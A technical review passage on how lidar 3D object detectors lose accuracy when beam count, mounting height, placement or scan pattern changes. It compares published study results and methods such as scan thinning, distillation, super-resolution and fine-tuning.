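Ding and colleagues tested whether thinned scans can stand in for a sparse lidar. Within 50 m, pedestrian AP was 0.95 with the real 16-beam lidar and 0.67 with 128-beam scans thinned to 16 beams. At 64 beams, however, the thinned scans gave better results than the real lidar up to 70 m. Wider gaps between beams explain part of the shortfall at 16 beams. Keeping every eighth beam of the 128-beam lidar leaves gaps of about 2.8°, while 16 beams spread evenly over 30° are 2° apart. Thinned data is therefore only a rough guide to how a real sensor change affects detection,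 and it can understate or overstate performance.

Adding cameras doesn't reliably prevent this loss of accuracy. In the *RESOLVE* tests, detectors that combined camera and lidar data did well when they were tested with the same lidar they had trained on. One of them, BEVFusion, came within 0.3 points of a similar lidar-only detector while using 16 beams instead of 64. When the lidar differed from the one used in training, BEVFusion lost much of its accuracy, and another combined detector, UniTR, fell to an mAP of almost zero in some pairings of training and test lidars. Ding and colleagues attribute UniTR's drop to its reliance on lidar data to anchor image features in space.

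### Which detector designs cope best

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger compared six detectors by training each on one of their three datasets at a time and testing it on the other two. The table gives the averages for cars and vans.

| Detector | Type | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP at IoU 0.4 | Domain gap at 0.7 | Domain gap at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxel | 30.6 | 70.4 | 47.6% | 16.0% |
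| CenterPoint | voxel | 28.6 | 68.1 | 49.7% | 18.0% |
| PointPillars | pillar | 23.0 | 63.9 | 56.4% | 21.5% |
| DSVT | pillar, transformer | 33.4 | 68.4 | 47.7% | 20.1% |
| IA-SSD | point | 34.7 | 66.1 | 41.5% | 18.3% |
| PV-RCNN++ | voxel and point | 37.2 | 71.2 | 42.8% | 16.2% |

SECOND found cars well in unfamiliar data but placed them imprecisely, which is consistent with the detail lost when points are grouped into voxels. IA-SSD, which works directly on points, was better at placing boxes than at finding cars. PV-RCNN++, which uses both voxels and points, had the highest AP at both thresholds. These averages reflect every difference between the datasets, so they measure transfer in general more than the effect of beam count.

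The ranking looks different when only the lidar changes. Fang and colleagues say PointRCNN is especially sensitive because its features depend directly on how the points are arranged, but their results support this only weakly. Between the simulated 64- and 32-beam lidars, PointRCNN's domain gap was 23%, and the gaps for all five detectors they tested ranged from 21% to 28%. Between 64 and 16 beams, its gap was 42%, but those of SECOND, PV-RCNN and CenterPoint were within two percentage points of it.

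PointPillars had the smallest gap in both cases, 21% and 34%, which fits the idea that missing rows seldom empty a pillar. But CenterPoint still had a higher mAP on both sparse lidars after the change, so PointPillars wasn't the best choice.

The evidence on transformers, networks that relate distant parts of a scan, is also mixed. Eskandar found that a transformer combined with point features performed best on average across six kinds of transfer, including changes of location and weather. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger found no such benefit, but their transformer, DSVT, doesn't use point features. On the thinned KITTI scans, Eskandar's transformer had no advantage for cars either. Its AP was 76.3 with 32 beams and 55.6 with 16, while the best detectors without a transformer reached 77.6 and 56.1.

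The number of beams affected car detection more than the choice of detector did. With 32 beams, the best and worst of Eskandar's nine detectors were 7 points of AP apart. Going from 32 to 16 beams lowered each detector's AP by 17 to 27 points.

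## Lidar mounting height, placement and scan pattern

Two lidars with the same beam count can record very different scans of the same street if one is mounted on a car and the other on a truck. Each sensor emits its beams at fixed angles, so its height and tilt determine where they land. The scan pattern, the path the beams sweep across the scene, also affects how the points are arranged on an object.

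### What changes when the lidar sits higher

A lidar measures heights relative to itself. If it is mounted on a car roof at 1.8 m, the road is at −1.8 m and the top of a 1.5 m high car is at −0.3 m. If it is mounted on a truck at 3.4 m, they are at −3.4 m and −1.9 m. A network trained on the car's data has had few examples of cars that far below the sensor. Voxel detectors also cover only a limited range of heights. If the grid runs from 3 m below the sensor to 1 m above it, it cuts off the lowest 40 cm of every object on the road in the truck's scan.

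The higher lidar's beams also reach objects at a steeper downward angle. A car roof that is 2 m long and starts 20 m away spans only 0.08° vertically when viewed from a height of 1.8 m, so a lidar with a beam every 0.43° usually misses it and records only the rear of the car. From a height of 3.4 m, the roof spans 0.49°, enough for about one ring of points on a surface that nearly always had no points in the training data.

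The rear of a car 20 m away lies between 0.9° and 5.1° below the horizon when seen from a car roof, and between 5.4° and 9.6° below it when seen from the truck. This difference hardly changes the number of lidar rings on the car's rear if the beams are evenly spaced. The number can fall if the beams are concentrated near the horizon, as in the 80-beam lidar that Cui and colleagues measured.

Mounting height affects occlusion most. An obstacle of height h at distance d hides the road from a lidar at height H out to a distance of d · H / (H − h). A car 1.5 m high and 10 m ahead hides the road out to 60 m for the car-mounted lidar, but only to 18 m for the higher, truck-mounted one. If a pedestrian 1.7 m tall stands behind that car, 20 m from the lidar, the car-mounted lidar records only the top 50 cm of the person, while the truck-mounted one records the whole body. The truck's scan contains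 more information, but it differs from the scans used to train the network.

### The blind zone and the rings on the road

A beam that points down at an angle α reaches flat ground at a distance of H / tan α. The steepest beam therefore sets the radius of the blind zone, the area around the lidar where no beam touches the road:

blind zone radius = H / tan α_max

| Steepest downward beam | Example | Lidar at 1.8 m | Lidar at 3.4 m |
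|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | nuScenes | 3.1 m | 5.9 m |
| 23.6° | KITTI | 4.1 m | 7.8 m |
| 17.6° | Waymo Open, main lidar | 5.7 m | 10.7 m |
| 12.5° | M1, a solid-state lidar | 8.1 m | 15.3 m |

Taller objects reach up into the beams, so the lidar misses them only at shorter distances. It gets no points from an object of height t that is closer than (H − t) / tan α_max. With KITTI's field of view, a child 1 m tall is below the steepest beam within 1.8 m of the car's lidar, an area mostly inside the car's outline. For the truck's lidar, the distance is 5.5 m. Retraining can't recover an object that has no points, so large vehicles need additional lidars lower down.

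The other rings on the road also move outwards by a factor of 1.9, the ratio of the two heights. A beam pointing 2° down meets the road 52 m from the car and 97 m from the truck. At any given distance, however, the higher lidar's rings are closer together. At 20 m, beams 0.43° apart produce rings 1.7 m apart for the car and 0.9 m apart for the truck.

Tilt has a different effect, because the error it causes grows with distance. If a lidar leans forward by 2°, an object 40 m ahead appears 1.4 m too high in the sensor's coordinates. If the lidar's highest beam normally points 2° upwards, the tilt makes that beam horizontal in the forward direction, so the lidar misses any part of an object ahead that is above its mounting height.

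### What moving the origin to the ground removes

Engineers can correct the height coordinates by adding the mounting height to every point:

z_ground = z_lidar + H

Adding the lidar's mounting height to each point's z coordinate puts the road at 0 and the roof of a 1.5 m tall car at 1.5 m, whether the lidar is mounted on a car or a truck. On flat ground and with a level sensor, this completely removes the height offset between the two vehicles' data, and the voxel grid no longer cuts off the bottom of objects. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger made this correction before comparing their car and truck data. If the lidar is tilted, engineers must also rotate the points back by the tilt angle.

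Both corrections only relabel the points the lidar recorded. They don't change which surfaces the beams hit, so the steeper view, the shadows behind obstacles, the blind zone and the ring spacing remain.

### Placement studies that retrain the detector

Two simulation studies compare ways of arranging four 16-beam lidars on a car roof. Both use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that can repeat the same traffic for each arrangement. *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) records about 45,000 frames per placement and fine-tunes KITTI-trained detectors separately on each placement's data. *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses 11,200 training frames and 2,400 validation frames per placement in its Place3D framework.

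Both studies train their detectors on each placement, so the results measure how good a placement is. They don't show what happens to a fixed detector when its lidars move. The table gives AP for cars. "Center" is a vertical stack in the middle of the roof, "Line" is a row across it, and "rolled" means the outer lidars lean sideways.

| Placement | Hu: PV-RCNN | Hu: PointRCNN | Li: PointPillars | Li: CenterPoint | Li: BEVFusion-L |
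|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 52.2 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Line | 55.5 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Line, rolled | 54.5 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 50.8 |
| Pyramid | 57.4 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 55.9 | 51.0 |
| Pyramid, rolled | 53.9 | 36.9 | 46.1 | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| Trapezoid | 57.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 56.4 | 50.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that placement can change AP by up to 10%. That figure comes from PointRCNN, which gained 9.8 points between the Center and Line placements. For the voxel detectors and PV-RCNN, AP varied by 5 to 7 points across the four unrolled placements. In the Place3D tests, the spread was at most 3.3 points. The placement that Li and colleagues found with an optimisation algorithm beat the best conventional one by less than a point.

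The studies' results also differ on which placement is best. Hu and colleagues found that Center was the worst of the four unrolled placements for cars with all six detectors they tested. In the table from Place3D, however, it was the best conventional placement for two of the three detectors. Rolling the outer lidars lowered AP in Hu and colleagues' tests, but in Place3D it helped Line and made almost no difference to Pyramid. Point density may be one reason for these differences, since the Place3D lidars are much sparser.

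The best placement also depends on the object. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the Pyramid placement gave PV-RCNN its highest AP for cars, while Trapezoid was better for a class that combined large vans with cyclists. Li and colleagues report that raising the average height of the four lidars improved detection, probably by widening their view, and that varying their heights also helped. A higher lidar can therefore improve detection once the detector has trained on its data.

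### A fixed detector on an unfamiliar placement

The losses are much larger without retraining. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with a track on this problem. Teams trained lidar detectors on simulated data from four placements, and the organisers tested them on six others. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, says the test set had 10,000 frames and its sensor positions stayed secret.

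The baseline detector, BEVFusion-L, scored 87.9 mAP on the known placements and 60.5 on the new ones. One team measured 63.0 for the same baseline on the new placements, so the loss was about 25 to 27 points. Boxes that matched a true object were still only 12 cm off on average. Most of the loss therefore came from missed objects and false alarms, and position errors contributed little.

The challenge had no detector trained on the target data for comparison, so some of the loss may come from harder scenes or from placements that are worse for any detector. In most of the retraining studies' tests, placement changed AP by 7 points or less, which suggests a limit to how much of the loss worse placements can explain. If the secret placements were similar in quality to those in the retraining studies, most of the 25-point loss came from the mismatch with the training data.

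Malić and colleagues attribute the failure to a "geometric shortcut". Most lidar detectors receive the absolute coordinates of each point, so the network can learn where objects usually are instead of what they look like. The team's detector describes each small group of points by its mean and covariance, which capture local shape. This description needs at least three neighbouring points, so the team switched to an ordinary detector for objects beyond 30 m.

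The winning entry scored 78.4 on the new placements, but that result doesn't show that the local features were the reason. The team also merged ten consecutive scans, trained on the validation data, and ran its detectors on ten randomly altered copies of each frame, then pooled the boxes and discarded duplicates. It tested the local features separately on known placements, where they raised mAP by 1.7 points. Averaging the class scores in the team's table gives a gain of only 0.7 points.

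Another team's results suggest that sparse input is a large part of the problem. Merging consecutive scans raised its mAP on the new placements from 60.5 to 72.9, and adding training data from mixed placements raised it to 74.3. The gap also persisted in stronger systems; the runner-up's detector scored 90.4 on known placements and 74.6 on new ones in the team's own comparison.

The loss is smaller on real vehicles. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses data recorded in Japan with a robotaxi and a self-driving bus, labelled under the same rules. The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around it. The bus carries 40-beam lidars at its front, rear and front corners, plus short-range units, because a single roof lidar would leave large blind spots beside its tall body.

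The detector CenterPoint scored an mAP of 53.1 on data from the bus after training on robotaxi data and 62.0 after training on bus data, a domain gap of 14%. Nearly all of the loss was in detecting other buses, for which the detector trained on robotaxi data scored 36.4, compared with 86.6 for one trained on data from both vehicles. For cars, the scores were 72.0 and 75.0, and for pedestrians the detector trained on robotaxi data scored slightly higher.

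A shortage of training examples may partly explain the failure on buses. The robotaxi-trained detector scored only 49.7 on buses even when tested on robotaxi data, and adding the other vehicle's data to training raised the score to 66.4. The two vehicles' lidars also have different beam counts, so the 14% can't be attributed to placement alone.

### From cars to drones and walking robots

Moving a lidar from a car to a drone or a four-legged robot is an extreme change in height and tilt. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection*, by Liang, Kong and colleagues, introduces Pi3DET, a dataset of recordings from all three platforms, each with a 64-beam lidar. The average lidar point was 0.4 m below the car's sensor, 2.6 m below the drone's and 0.9 m above the four-legged robot's. The car's roll and pitch stayed under 5°, while the other two platforms tilted by up to 20°.

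The next table compares detectors trained on the car's data with detectors trained on the target data. Each cell gives the result at an IoU threshold of 0.7, then at 0.5.

| Detector | Tested on | AP after transfer | AP of target-trained detector | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | quadruped | 26.8 / 39.2 | 40.2 / 55.0 | 33% / 29% |
| PV-RCNN | drone | 36.6 / 56.2 | 46.1 / 66.1 | 21% / 15% |
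| Voxel R-CNN | quadruped | 31.2 / 44.2 | 39.7 / 55.2 | 21% / 20% |
| Voxel R-CNN | drone | 38.0 / 52.5 | 46.5 / 61.4 | 18% / 15% |

Transfer between the drone and the quadruped was worse. After training on the quadruped's data, PV-RCNN reached an AP of only 11.1 on the drone's at the strict threshold, a gap of 76%. The gap was 49% in the opposite direction. These results are consistent with an effect of height, since these two platforms are furthest apart in height, but their recording locations and amounts of training data also differ.

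In a second set of tests on Pi3DET, Liang and colleagues compared 18 detectors. With boxes compared only from above, ignoring height, the car-trained PV-RCNN scored 63.3 on the car and 60.1 on the drone. With height included, the scores were 56.6 and 39.7. The drone-trained detector had a similar gap on the drone, with 67.7 from above and 46.1 in full 3D, so vertical positions are harder to estimate from a drone even after training on its data.

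Liang and colleagues also tested a coordinate correction on Pi3DET. They rotated the robots' scans until they were level and shifted them to the car's sensor height. The table shows how much of the loss this correction recovered for Voxel R-CNN, measured by the closed gap.

| Tested on | Closed gap at IoU 0.7 | Closed gap at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 15% | 78% |
| Quadruped | 12% | 48% |

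Using the correct coordinates helped the detector find many of the objects it had missed, but did little to make the boxes fit more precisely. The remaining loss may come from differences that changing the coordinates cannot remove, such as which sides of an object the lidar records.

Results from the cross-platform track of the RoboSense Challenge suggest that levelling helps. The winning team estimated the ground plane in every scan and aligned the points with it, which added 5.1 points of mAP to a detector that had already been trained on six driving datasets. The detector's final mAP on the quadruped was 58.5. Kong and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the baseline, so the total improvement is uncertain.

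Point-based detectors were less sensitive to the change of platform. IA-SSD scored 34.9 on the car and 35.8 on the drone, although its car score was much lower than PV-RCNN's. On the quadruped, it had the highest AP of the standard detectors, at 24.9. However, the paper reports two different APs for Voxel R-CNN on the same transfer to the quadruped, 21.6 in this comparison and 31.2 in the earlier one, so small differences between detectors mean little.

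### Spinning and solid-state lidars

A solid-state lidar has no rotating head and scans a fixed window in front of the vehicle. The M1, a model for production cars, covers 120° by 25° in a zigzag. For *CMD*, Deng, Ye and colleagues mounted the M1 on one vehicle with two spinning lidars, the 128-beam OS1-128 and the 32-beam XT32. They placed the sensors close together, synchronised them to within a millisecond and moved the coordinate origin to the ground. Scenes and labels are therefore the same for all three, and mounting height has almost no effect on comparisons between them.

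Beam count is a poor guide to how these lidars differ. Their listed resolutions imply that the M1 puts about 145 points on the rear of a car 40 m away, the OS1-128 about 45 and the XT32 about 32. The OS1-128 has four times as many beams as the XT32 but puts only about 40% more points on the car, because it spreads its beams over a taller field of view and takes half as many measurements per ring.

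Deng and colleagues trained Voxel R-CNN separately on data from each of three lidars and tested each trained model on all three. The scores are mAP over cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Trained on | Tested on OS1-128 | Tested on XT32 | Tested on M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS1-128 (spinning) | 26.4 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| XT32 (spinning) | 6.3 | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| M1 (solid-state) | 6.9 | 14.1 | 30.1 |

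The domain gaps range from 47% to 76%, far above the 5% or 6% that Richter and colleagues found between two spinning lidars on one roof. The scan pattern can't be the main reason for these larger gaps, because the largest is from the XT32 to the OS1-128, which are both spinning lidars, and the smallest is from the solid-state M1 to the XT32.

Much of the loss comes from sensors using different scales for intensity, the strength of the reflected pulse recorded for each lidar point. The OS1-128 reports intensity on a scale up to 512, and the other sensors use a scale up to 256. When Deng and colleagues converted the intensities to similar distributions, mAP for transfer from the M1 to the OS1-128 rose from 6.9 to 17.1, which closed more than half of the gap. For transfer from the OS1-128 to the XT32, it rose from 11.8 to 16.5. Domain gaps of 35% and 38% remained, and these include the effects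 of point density as well as scan pattern.

The loss also depends strongly on the type and distance of the object. A detector moved from the OS1-128 to the M1 without correction had an AP of 56.5 for cars within 30 m, compared with 70.6 for one trained on the M1. For pedestrians at all distances, its AP was 1.1, compared with 17.5. Deng and colleagues suggest that intensity matters more for small objects because they receive few points.

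## Training lidar detectors to tolerate other sensors

Moving the coordinate origin to the ground and rescaling intensity values are easy corrections, but they don't change how densely the points fall on an object. To handle differences in density, engineers can remove points from the training scans, train the network to produce similar features at every density, or fill in sparse scans before detection. If they have labelled recordings from the new vehicle, they can also fine-tune the detector, which means continuing its training on those recordings.

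Training can close what Richter and colleagues call the training gap, but not the inference gap, so the fair comparison for these methods is with a detector trained on data from the target sensor.

### Thinning dense scans and learning from a dense-data teacher

A company with labelled scans from a dense lidar can delete points until each scan resembles the output of a sparser lidar, then train a detector on the remaining points. The labels stay valid because the objects haven't moved. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea. The method needs only the new sensor's beam count, vertical field of view and number of points per ring, not recordings from it.

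Many datasets don't record which beam produced each point, so the procedure starts by grouping the points by vertical angle with a clustering algorithm. The next step is to work out how many beams to keep so that the vertical spacing matches the new lidar:

beams to keep = target beams × (source field of view / target field of view)

Wei and colleagues thin Waymo Open scans to match the density of nuScenes scans. The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over 40° vertically, which is as dense as 16 beams over the 20° that Waymo's main lidar covers, so they keep 16 of Waymo's 64 beams. Waymo's rings also have about twice as many points as those in nuScenes, so they drop every second point on the remaining rings. This leaves about an eighth of the original scan.

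Thinning discards detail that could still be useful during training, and distillation recovers part of it. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce what another (the teacher) computes. Here both have the same design. The teacher has trained on full scans, and the student receives the thinned version of each scene. The student minimises

L = L_detection + λ · L_mimic

L_detection is the usual error against the labels. L_mimic is the average distance between the two networks' features on the bird's-eye-view map. λ sets the weight of L_mimic and is 1 in these experiments. Wei and colleagues compare the features only in 128 candidate regions per scan, half of which match objects and half background. They discard the teacher after training, so the method adds no computation in the vehicle.

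For large changes in beam count, the method trains detectors in steps. A 64-beam teacher trains a 32-beam student, which then becomes the teacher for a 16-beam student. This improved AP by about one point over going directly from 64 to 16 beams.

To isolate the effect of beam count, Wei and colleagues trained PointPillars on KITTI's 64-beam scans and tested it on scans with some beams removed. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7 and KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level.

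| Test scans | Direct transfer | Thinning only | Thinning and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points per ring | 57.8 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points per ring | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

The detector in the "thinning only" column is effectively the target-trained one, because its training and test scans were thinned the same way. The distilled student therefore scored 2 to 4 points higher than the usual reference. It could do this because it learned from dense recordings of the same scenes, which a team with only a sparse lidar wouldn't have. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, since the student starts from the teacher's trained weights. At 32 beams, starting from those weights alone raised AP from 67.0 to 68.7.

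The move from Waymo Open to nuScenes is harder, since the streets, cars and labels change along with the lidar. With the same IoU threshold, distillation raised AP from 12.1 to 19.1 for PointPillars, from 21.5 to 25.6 for PV-RCNN, and from 17.2 to 22.9 for SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND with an extra output that estimates box overlap. *Improving Generalization Ability for 3D Object Detection by Learning Sparsity-invariant Features* (Lu, Lin and Hsu, 2025) lists an AP of 34.9 for a SECOND-IoU trained on nuScenes, so distillation closed 32% of that detector's gap and left 12 points. Since the method left no gap on KITTI, where only the density changed, most of those 12 points probably come from differences that thinning can't imitate, such as the streets, the labelling rules and the exact beam angles.

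Matching a detector to one sensor also makes it less accurate on the other. As Wei and colleagues thinned the Waymo training data further, SECOND-IoU improved on nuScenes but fell from 54.0 to 40.0 on Waymo's own full scans. A company that runs both lidars would need a separate detector for each.

The method also works only from a denser lidar to a sparser one. By the formula above, nuScenes scans would need 128 beams to match the vertical spacing of Waymo's lidar, but they have 32. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) reports the same problem in segmentation, where a network labels every point instead of drawing boxes. When the new sensor was denser than the one used for training, simpler variants of a thinning-based method called DGLSS did better than the full method. A possible solution is to merge consecutive scans into a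 dense model of the scene and use it to compute what another lidar would record, but that requires accurate sensor specifications.

### Learning features that don't depend on density

Wei and colleagues' method requires knowing the target lidar in advance. Lu and colleagues instead try to train a single detector that works at many densities, using labelled data from one dense lidar and no information about the target.

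They make several thinned versions of each training scan, with different beam counts, and let the detector's confidence scores decide which one to train on. The current detector runs on every version, and the boxes it returns are matched to the labels. For each version, Lu and colleagues average the confidence scores of the boxes whose IoU with a true object exceeds a threshold:

S = (sum of confidence scores of matched boxes) / (number of matched boxes)

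They then adjust S for how often they have already used each beam count, so that no single count dominates, and train on the version with the lowest result. They reason that low confidence marks a density the detector hasn't yet learned to handle, whereas a random choice would often pick a familiar one. One weakness of S is that the average excludes objects the detector misses completely. If only nearby, easy cars remain detectable at 16 beams, S could stay high even though the detector is failing.

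A frozen teacher then processes the full scan while the student processes the chosen thinned one, and two extra losses compare their features. The first, feature content alignment, penalises differences between the teacher's and student's features for the same candidate object, much as in *LiDAR Distillation*. The second encourages the student's features for two candidates to be similar when the teacher's are, even if the individual values differ from the teacher's.

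The table compares both methods for SECOND-IoU trained on Waymo Open. AP is again in full 3D at a threshold of 0.7.

| Method | AP on nuScenes | Points below target-trained detector | Change in AP on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 17.2 | 17.6 | – |
| LiDAR Distillation | 22.9 | 12.0 | −14.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | 22.3 | 12.6 | −4.4 |

Lu and colleagues trained their detector without knowing the target lidar. It scored only half a point lower on nuScenes than a detector trained with distillation, and it kept far more of its accuracy on the original sensor. With PV-RCNN, their method raised AP on nuScenes from 21.5 to 25.8, again about the same as with distillation. Their approach is therefore more practical for a mixed fleet.

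The confidence-based choice accounts for little of the improvement. Training on randomly chosen beam counts raised AP on nuScenes from 17.2 to 20.2. Choosing them by confidence added 0.7 points, and the two losses together added another 1.5. An older augmentation method called RBRS, which resamples the training scans to change their density, reached 21.8. Training on random beam counts would be a sensible start for a team short of time.

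Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on KITTI, where AP rose from 27.5 to 53.6. Density probably does not explain most of this gain, since Eskandar used an anchor experiment to trace most of the loss between these datasets to car size. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, randomly scaling the cars in the training data, without changing the beams, raised AP to 51.4.

### Filling in the missing rings

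Super-resolution changes the detector's input rather than the detector. A second network adds points to the sparse scan so that it looks like one from the dense lidar the detector was trained on. This suits a company that can't retrain its detector, for example because it came from a supplier.

Most super-resolution methods work on the range image, a grid with one row per lidar beam. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Learning-Based LiDAR Super-Resolution for Autonomous Driving* (Goo, Zeng and Boehm, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A network receives an image with, for example, 16 rows and predicts one with 64 rows and the same number of columns. Training minimises the average difference between the distances in the predicted image and those in a real 64-row image. The software then converts each predicted pixel back to a 3D point. Because two lidars can't record perfectly aligned scans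 of the same scene, researchers usually make the 16-row inputs by removing rows from 64-row images.

Simple interpolation between lidar rings can create false points at the edges of objects. If one ring hits a car at 20 m and the next passes over it to a wall at 30 m, interpolation puts a point at 25 m, where there is nothing. Some networks reduce such errors by running several times, with different random parts switched off each time, and deleting the points on which the runs disagree.

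The same three researchers tested the effect on detection in *Sensor Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection via LiDAR Super-Resolution*. They thinned KITTI scans from 64 to 16 beams and used three networks to restore them to 64 rows. They then ran four detectors, trained only on real 64-beam scans, on the results. LiDAR-SR is a convolutional network, TULIP is a transformer, and FLASH is the researchers' own extension of TULIP. The table shows mAP over cars, pedestrians and cyclists at a threshold of 0.7 and moderate difficulty.

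| Detector | 16 beams | LiDAR-SR | TULIP | FLASH | Real 64 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 12.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| SECOND | 9.4 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 40.3 | 52.0 |
| PointRCNN | 6.2 | 12.7 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 39.8 | 49.5 |

FLASH recovered 73% to 81% of the difference between 16 and 64 beams, leaving a gap of 7 to 12 points. In Goo and colleagues' own figures, TULIP already recovered half of PointPillars' loss, so the figures don't support their conclusion that PointPillars hardly benefits until the reconstruction is very good.

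This experiment uses the detector's score on real 64-beam scans as its reference. It did not include a detector trained on 16-beam scans, so we don't know how super-resolution compares with simply retraining the detector. The same labelled KITTI scans, thinned to 16 beams, would have provided enough training data for that comparison.

The starting scores also look too low. If PointPillars averages 10.5 over three classes, its AP for cars can't exceed 31.6. Wei and colleagues measured 47.5 for cars with the same detector, beam count, threshold and difficulty level. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a low starting score makes the recovered share look larger.

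Earlier results were much less favourable. Wei and colleagues upsampled 32-beam KITTI scans for PointPillars. Interpolation lowered AP for cars from 65.9 to 54.6, and a small super-resolution network designed for ordinary images lowered it to 62.6. In *HALS* (2022), PointPillars scored 25.1 for cars on scans that LiDAR-SR had upsampled fourfold and 31.9 on those from a network called ILN. Both scores are well below the 47.5 that Wei and colleagues got from 16-beam scans without upsampling. Both methods distorted the shape of cars. LiDAR-SR left few points on their upper parts, and ILN repeated the same line near the bottom, which made them look like boxes.

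These results suggest that upsampling helps when the network is good and the original scan is so sparse that detection nearly fails. A 32-beam scan still contains most of the information a detector needs, and misplaced points can hurt detection more than the extra density helps.

Goo and colleagues note in their survey that super-resolution networks trained on Velodyne lidars often fail on other products, whose beam patterns and noise differ. The detection experiment avoided this problem because its thinned scans came from the lidar used in training. The restored scans had no intensity values, which some detectors use to tell pedestrians from background.

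### Whether invented points create false objects

Points in the wrong place can produce false detections. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) examined ghost points, which arise when a laser pulse reflects off glass and make a person appear to stand behind it. A PV-RCNN detector trained on KITTI detected 67.9% of these ghosts as pedestrians. After a filter removed ghost points, the rate was 1.34%. Reflections are a severe case, though, because they copy the shape of a real person, whereas errors from upsampling are more often scattered points or smeared edges.

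Upsampling networks make errors often enough to matter. In *Physics-Aware Diffusion for LiDAR Point Cloud Densification*, Zhang and Laganière (2026) measured the share of generated points that lay in space a laser beam had passed through unobstructed. On nuScenes scans, this share ranged from 4.0% for their method to 12.7% for the worst of the others. Their method produces about 142,000 points per scan, so even 4% means several thousand points in empty space.

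To reduce the number of points in empty space, the method only moves points nearer or farther along fixed laser directions. It also trains the network on directions known to be empty, so that it learns to leave them empty, and penalises points that block a beam's known path. Without that penalty, the share of points in empty space rose from 4.0% to 12.4%.

Detection still improved on balance. When Zhang and Laganière gave the denser nuScenes scans to existing detectors without retraining them, mAP rose from 56.3 to 61.1 for CenterPoint and from 61.2 to 65.6 for VoxelNeXt. False alarms lower AP, so the gain from newly found objects must have outweighed the loss from any false ones. The lidar was the same before and after, so this is evidence about invented points in general, not about a change of sensor.

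Neither this study nor the one with FLASH counts false detections separately. A detector's mAP can rise even when it reports a few more pedestrians that aren't there, which matters if the car brakes for them. The claim that better upsampling avoids false alarms is plausible but rests on example images and overall scores.

Another option is to restrict where the network may add points. In *DiffRefine*, Shin, He and colleagues (2025) generate points only inside boxes that the detector has already proposed. They observed that after a change of dataset, these boxes are often in the right place but get a low score for containing an object, so the detector discards them. Extra points on the object's surface can recover these detections without filling the rest of the scene. A wrong proposal could also gain convincing points, so the method limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

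Computing time is another obstacle. Zhang and Laganière's method takes 156 milliseconds per scan on a powerful graphics card, or about six scans per second. Goo and colleagues state in their survey that driving requires 25 scans per second. FLASH avoids the repeated runs that TULIP uses to filter its output.

### Training on several vehicles, then fine-tuning

The simplest approach is to use labelled data from the new vehicle, when they exist. Tanaka and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with data from their robotaxi (about 21,000 frames) and bus (about 13,000).

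The recommended procedure first trains CenterPoint on data from both vehicles together, which teaches it features that work for either. It then trains the detector further on one vehicle's data alone, a step called downstream fine-tuning. This produces one detector per vehicle. Partial-layer fine-tuning changes only some of the network's layers during the second step.

The table shows results on the bus data. The mAP covers five classes and follows the nuScenes matching rule. For comparison, the target-trained detector scored 62.0.

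| Training | Share of bus data | mAP | AP, buses | AP, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi only (direct transfer) | none | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Robotaxi, then bus | 10% | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Robotaxi, then bus | 20% | 62.9 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| Robotaxi, then bus | 50% | 63.4 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| Robotaxi, then bus | 100% | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 100% | 64.5 | 86.6 | 63.9 |
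| Both together, then bus, all layers | 100% | 65.1 | 87.9 | 61.9 |
| Both together, then bus, some layers | 100% | 65.6 | 89.5 | 62.6 |

When all the bus data was used, every approach that also used robotaxi data beat the detector trained only on bus data, probably because the robotaxi recordings more than doubled the amount of training data. Combining the datasets also improved detection on the robotaxi's own data, where mAP rose from 58.6 to 63.3 with joint training and to 64.7 after partial-layer fine-tuning.

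Using the same labelling rules for both vehicles' data probably helped. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier study of four public datasets, in which a jointly trained CenterPoint scored lower on each dataset than a detector trained on that dataset alone. Those datasets differ in labels and locations as well as sensors.

The case for fine-tuning only some layers is weaker. CenterPoint has an encoder that summarises the points in each pillar, a backbone and neck that extract and combine spatial features, and a head that outputs the boxes. Tanaka and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning only the backbone and neck. They argue that sensor placement mainly affects spatial features, while the objects and labelling rules that matter to the head stay the same. They justify leaving the encoder fixed by saying that both vehicles use the same kind of lidar, but one vehicle's main lidar has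 128 beams and the other's has 40.

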